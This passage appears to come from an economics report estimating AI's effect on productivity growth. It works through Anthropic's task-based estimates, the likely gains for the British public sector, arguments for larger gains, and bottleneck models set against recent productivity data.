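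Aghion and Bunel's other method does include the costs of checking and integration. They look at how much faster productivity grew during earlier technological waves, which gives 1.3 percentage points of extra growth a year if AI matches electricity in Europe in the 1920s and 0.8 if it matches computers in the United States from the mid-1990s. Those growth figures already reflect what firms spent on retraining, reorganisation and mistakes. The method's weakness is that it assumes AI will match one of these waves.

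### Anthropic's estimate, before and after

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published an estimate in November 2025 based on 100,000 conversations with its chatbot. Claude estimated how long a professional would have needed for each task and how long the person and Claude took together. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI and took 80% less time with it. The researchers weighted each task by the wages paid for it across the US economy, assumed that everyone would adopt the tools within ten years, and counted no gain for tasks that did not appear in the sample. They calculated that AI would add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, or 1.1 points to total factor productivity growth.

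Anthropic warned that it could not see the time people spent checking and finishing the work outside the chat. In January 2026 it tried to correct for this, using a sample of a million conversations, by multiplying the time saved on each task by the rate at which Claude succeeded at it. The estimate fell from 1.8 points to 1.2 for the chatbot, and to 1.0 for businesses that had built Claude into their own software.

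This is the only forecast here that explicitly discounts for unreliable output, and the discount is probably too small. Claude succeeds on 66% of college-level tasks. If such a task takes 90 minutes by hand and 18 minutes with AI, Anthropic's method counts it as taking 31 minutes. But if the user has to do the whole task by hand after a failure, the average is 49 minutes, or 64 with a 15-minute check each time.

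| How the task is treated | Average time | Growth, if every task were like this |
|---|---|---|
| No failures and no checking | 18 min | 1.8 points a year |
| Anthropic's discount | 31 min | 1.2 |
| Failures redone by hand | 49 min | 0.7 |
| Failures redone by hand, plus a 15-minute check | 64 min | 0.4 |

The bottom rows are pessimistic, because people can often repair a failed draft. Anthropic also defends its discount by arguing that workers may use AI only for the parts of a task it does well, so they lose little if it would have failed on the rest. The discount should also shrink with practice, since Anthropic (2026) found in March that experienced users were more likely to get a successful result.

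Anthropic's choice of which tasks to include affects the estimate more than the discount does. The researchers left out tasks that appeared fewer than 200 times in the million conversations, a threshold they chose because it reproduced their earlier result of 1.8 points a year. Had they included every task that appeared at least 15 times, the estimate would have been about 5 points. The forecast is therefore good for comparing assumptions but weak as a prediction, since including rare tasks can nearly triple it.

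### The British public pay bill

The same method gives a rough estimate of the gain for the British public sector. In the cross-government Copilot trial, civil servants estimated that they saved 26 minutes a day, which is 5.9% of a 444-minute working day. The National Audit Office puts the cost of public sector staff at £260bn a year. If every public employee saved 5.9% of their time and used all the saved time well, the gain would be worth about £15.2bn a year.

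If half of public employees can use the tools and 60% of the gain remains after checking, repair and wasted minutes, the net gain is about 1.8% of the pay bill, or £4.6bn a year. Both shares are invented, so the table shows the net gain for a range of values.

| Employees who can use the tools | 20% of the gain survives | 40% survives | 60% survives | 80% survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | £0.8bn | £1.5bn | £2.3bn | £3.0bn |
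| 50% | £1.5bn | £3.0bn | £4.6bn | £6.1bn |
| 75% | £2.3bn | £4.6bn | £6.9bn | £9.1bn |

AI office assistants may apply to less than half of public-sector work. Civil servants make up only about 9% of Britain's 6.2 million public employees, and many of the others are nurses, teachers and police officers. Arnon estimates that in the United States AI could do about 75% of the work in office and administrative jobs, but 30% in education, 23% among healthcare practitioners and 21% in protective services such as policing.

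The share of the time saving that survives is also uncertain. If only 43% survives, as in the Business and Trade diaries, the gain is £3.3bn. The estimate of 26 minutes saved a day may be too high. If non-respondents saved nothing, the saving drops to 9 minutes a day and the central estimate falls to £1.6bn. Licences for half the workforce, at the 2025 list price, would use up about £860m of that.

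Even £4.6bn is about 0.15% of British GDP. Spread over ten years, it would add 0.015 percentage points a year to growth, compared with the 0.2 points that the OBR attributed to AI.

The government's own estimate of £45bn is much larger, and £36bn of it comes from automation. Parallel Parliament records a minister's answer that, in the initial analysis, AI could cut "baseline spend" by 31%. To gain the £36bn from pay alone, with the same invented shares, each user would have to save nearly three and a half hours a day. No office assistant in the government trials came close to saving that much time. A system that decided whole cases might do so if few of its decisions needed checking.

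The state's finances depend more on the rest of the economy, because faster growth brings in more tax. The OBR calculates that if productivity growth were half a percentage point lower than it expects, government borrowing could be £40bn higher. At that rate, losing all 0.2 points expected from AI would raise borrowing by up to £16bn, about as much as the £15bn margin by which the government is forecast to meet its main fiscal target. The true figure would be smaller, because the OBR expected AI's contribution to build up gradually.

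### The case for much larger gains

The trials behind these numbers tested tools from 2024 and early 2025. Anthropic's January estimate is also based on models the company has since replaced, and it assumed their abilities would stay constant for ten years. On METR's benchmark of programming tasks, the length of task a model can complete half the time rose from 2 hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to about 5 hours for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released after taking its sample.

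*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) estimates the effect of such progress from an experiment with consultants, data analysts and managers. Each year of improvement in the models cut the time a task took by about 8%. Projecting this forward gives a 175% gain in productivity per task, which the paper puts into Acemoglu's formula:

$$0.199 \times 1.751 \times 0.57 \approx 0.20$$

A 20% gain over ten years is nearly thirty times Acemoglu's result, but the calculation has two faults. It uses a 175% productivity gain where the formula takes a cost saving, which cannot exceed 100%. A worker who is 175% more productive saves 64% of the time, which reduces the gain to about 7%. The calculation also omits the share of tasks worth automating. Including it reduces the gain further, to 1.7% with Acemoglu's share of 23% or 3.6% with Aghion and Bunel's 50%. Even with both corrections, rapid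 progress raises the forecast substantially.

A more fundamental objection is that the formula counts only the gains from doing existing tasks more cheaply. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Acemoglu claims to assess AI's whole economic effect but leaves out the most important channels. One is research, since AI that speeds up science could raise the growth rate permanently instead of giving a one-time gain. Aghion and Bunel also leave this out and say their estimate is a lower bound in that sense.

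Agents strengthen the argument because they can remove whole steps and the handovers between them. Forecasters usually average exposure to AI task by task, which *The Jagged Global Economy* criticises as misleading when AI can do several linked tasks in a row. One check may then cover the whole sequence. Offices can also automate some checks where a second model can look up the original records, as in Lijo's test.

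Some forecasters now expect much faster change than any forecast in the table. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, sharply shortened its timelines in November 2026. All the contributors to its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

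If they are right, Acemoglu's values for exposure and saving are far too low. AI that outperformed experts at nearly everything would also check documents better than a caseworker, and human review would no longer improve accuracy enough to justify its cost. But a government could not drop the checks at once, because EU law will require human oversight of AI that decides benefit claims, and a department would need its own evidence that the system was reliable. Old systems and unsettled rules, which delayed Making Tax Digital, would still slow the government down.

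### Slow tasks and current figures

The economists' main reply to the argument from rapid progress is that the tasks AI does not speed up will hold back the total. Anthropic tested this in January 2026. If a job consists of several tasks, $\theta_i$ is the share of time that task $i$ takes and $k_i$ is how many times faster AI makes it, the speed-up for the whole job is

$$K = \left(\sum_i \theta_i k_i^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

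Here $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At $\sigma = 1$ the formula gives the same result as the standard method. At $\sigma = 0.5$ the tasks are poor substitutes, as when every permit needs both a letter and an assessment. Suppose AI speeds up tasks that take 40% of a caseworker's day and has no effect on the other 60%.

| AI makes the 40% faster by | Output with σ = 1 | Output with σ = 0.5 |
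|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 1.9 times | 1.5 times |
| 20 times | 3.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 100 times | 6.3 times | 1.7 times |

When tasks are poor substitutes for one another, nearly all the benefit comes from the fivefold speed-up, and a model twenty times faster than that adds little. Assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5 cut Anthropic's estimate of added productivity growth from 1.8 percentage points a year to between 0.7 and 0.9. Adding the discount for failed tasks brought it to 0.8 for the chatbot and 0.6 for business use. The discount lowers this estimate much less than it lowered the 1.8, because the slow tasks already limit the gain. With an elasticity of 1.5, where workers can shift towards the tasks AI does best, the estimate rises to between 2.2 and 2.6.

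Nobody knows the elasticity of substitution between tasks in government work. It is probably low for casework, where a permit office cannot issue more letters in place of assessments, and higher for policy teams, which can drop some of their work.

Jones and Tonetti explain how such limits affect growth over time. In their model, firms hand a task to a machine when it becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch saves nothing at first. Savings come later because machines improve faster than people, by at least 5 percentage points a year in Jones and Tonetti's historical data. At that rate, the task would be about 39% cheaper after ten years. If human checking made up a quarter of the task's cost at the time of the switch and never became faster, the task would be only 30% cheaper after ten years, and the saving could never exceed 75%.

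This model does not rule out very fast growth. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Davidson and colleagues find that growth could accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks if the automation of tasks advances quickly enough. AI would have to take over the slow tasks, including checking. Growth therefore depends heavily on whether checking stays a human task, which no forecaster has measured. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) argues more broadly that economists have rarely estimated directly how gains change across tasks and firms, although their forecasts depend on it.

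Recent data show no sign of a productivity surge. In March 2026 Goldman Sachs still saw no widespread productivity gains across the economy, Fortune reported. *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) reports that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That equals the average since 1947 and is at the low end of the range over the past two years. If Goldman's full 1.5 points were already being added to the 1.8% average since 2019, growth would be above 3%.

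Business surveys give a similar picture. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37%. Census Bureau figures reported by Fortune in December 2026 show that only a quarter of American businesses use AI at all. This low rate of use explains much of the missing growth and leaves room for larger gains later. Arnon's forecast has AI adding 0.01 percentage points to growth in 2025 and 0.09 in 2027, too little to detect in quarterly statistics, so he would expect ordinary growth in 2026. Such growth counts against the view that today's tools are already transforming output, but it is weak evidence about models that firms have not yet adopted.
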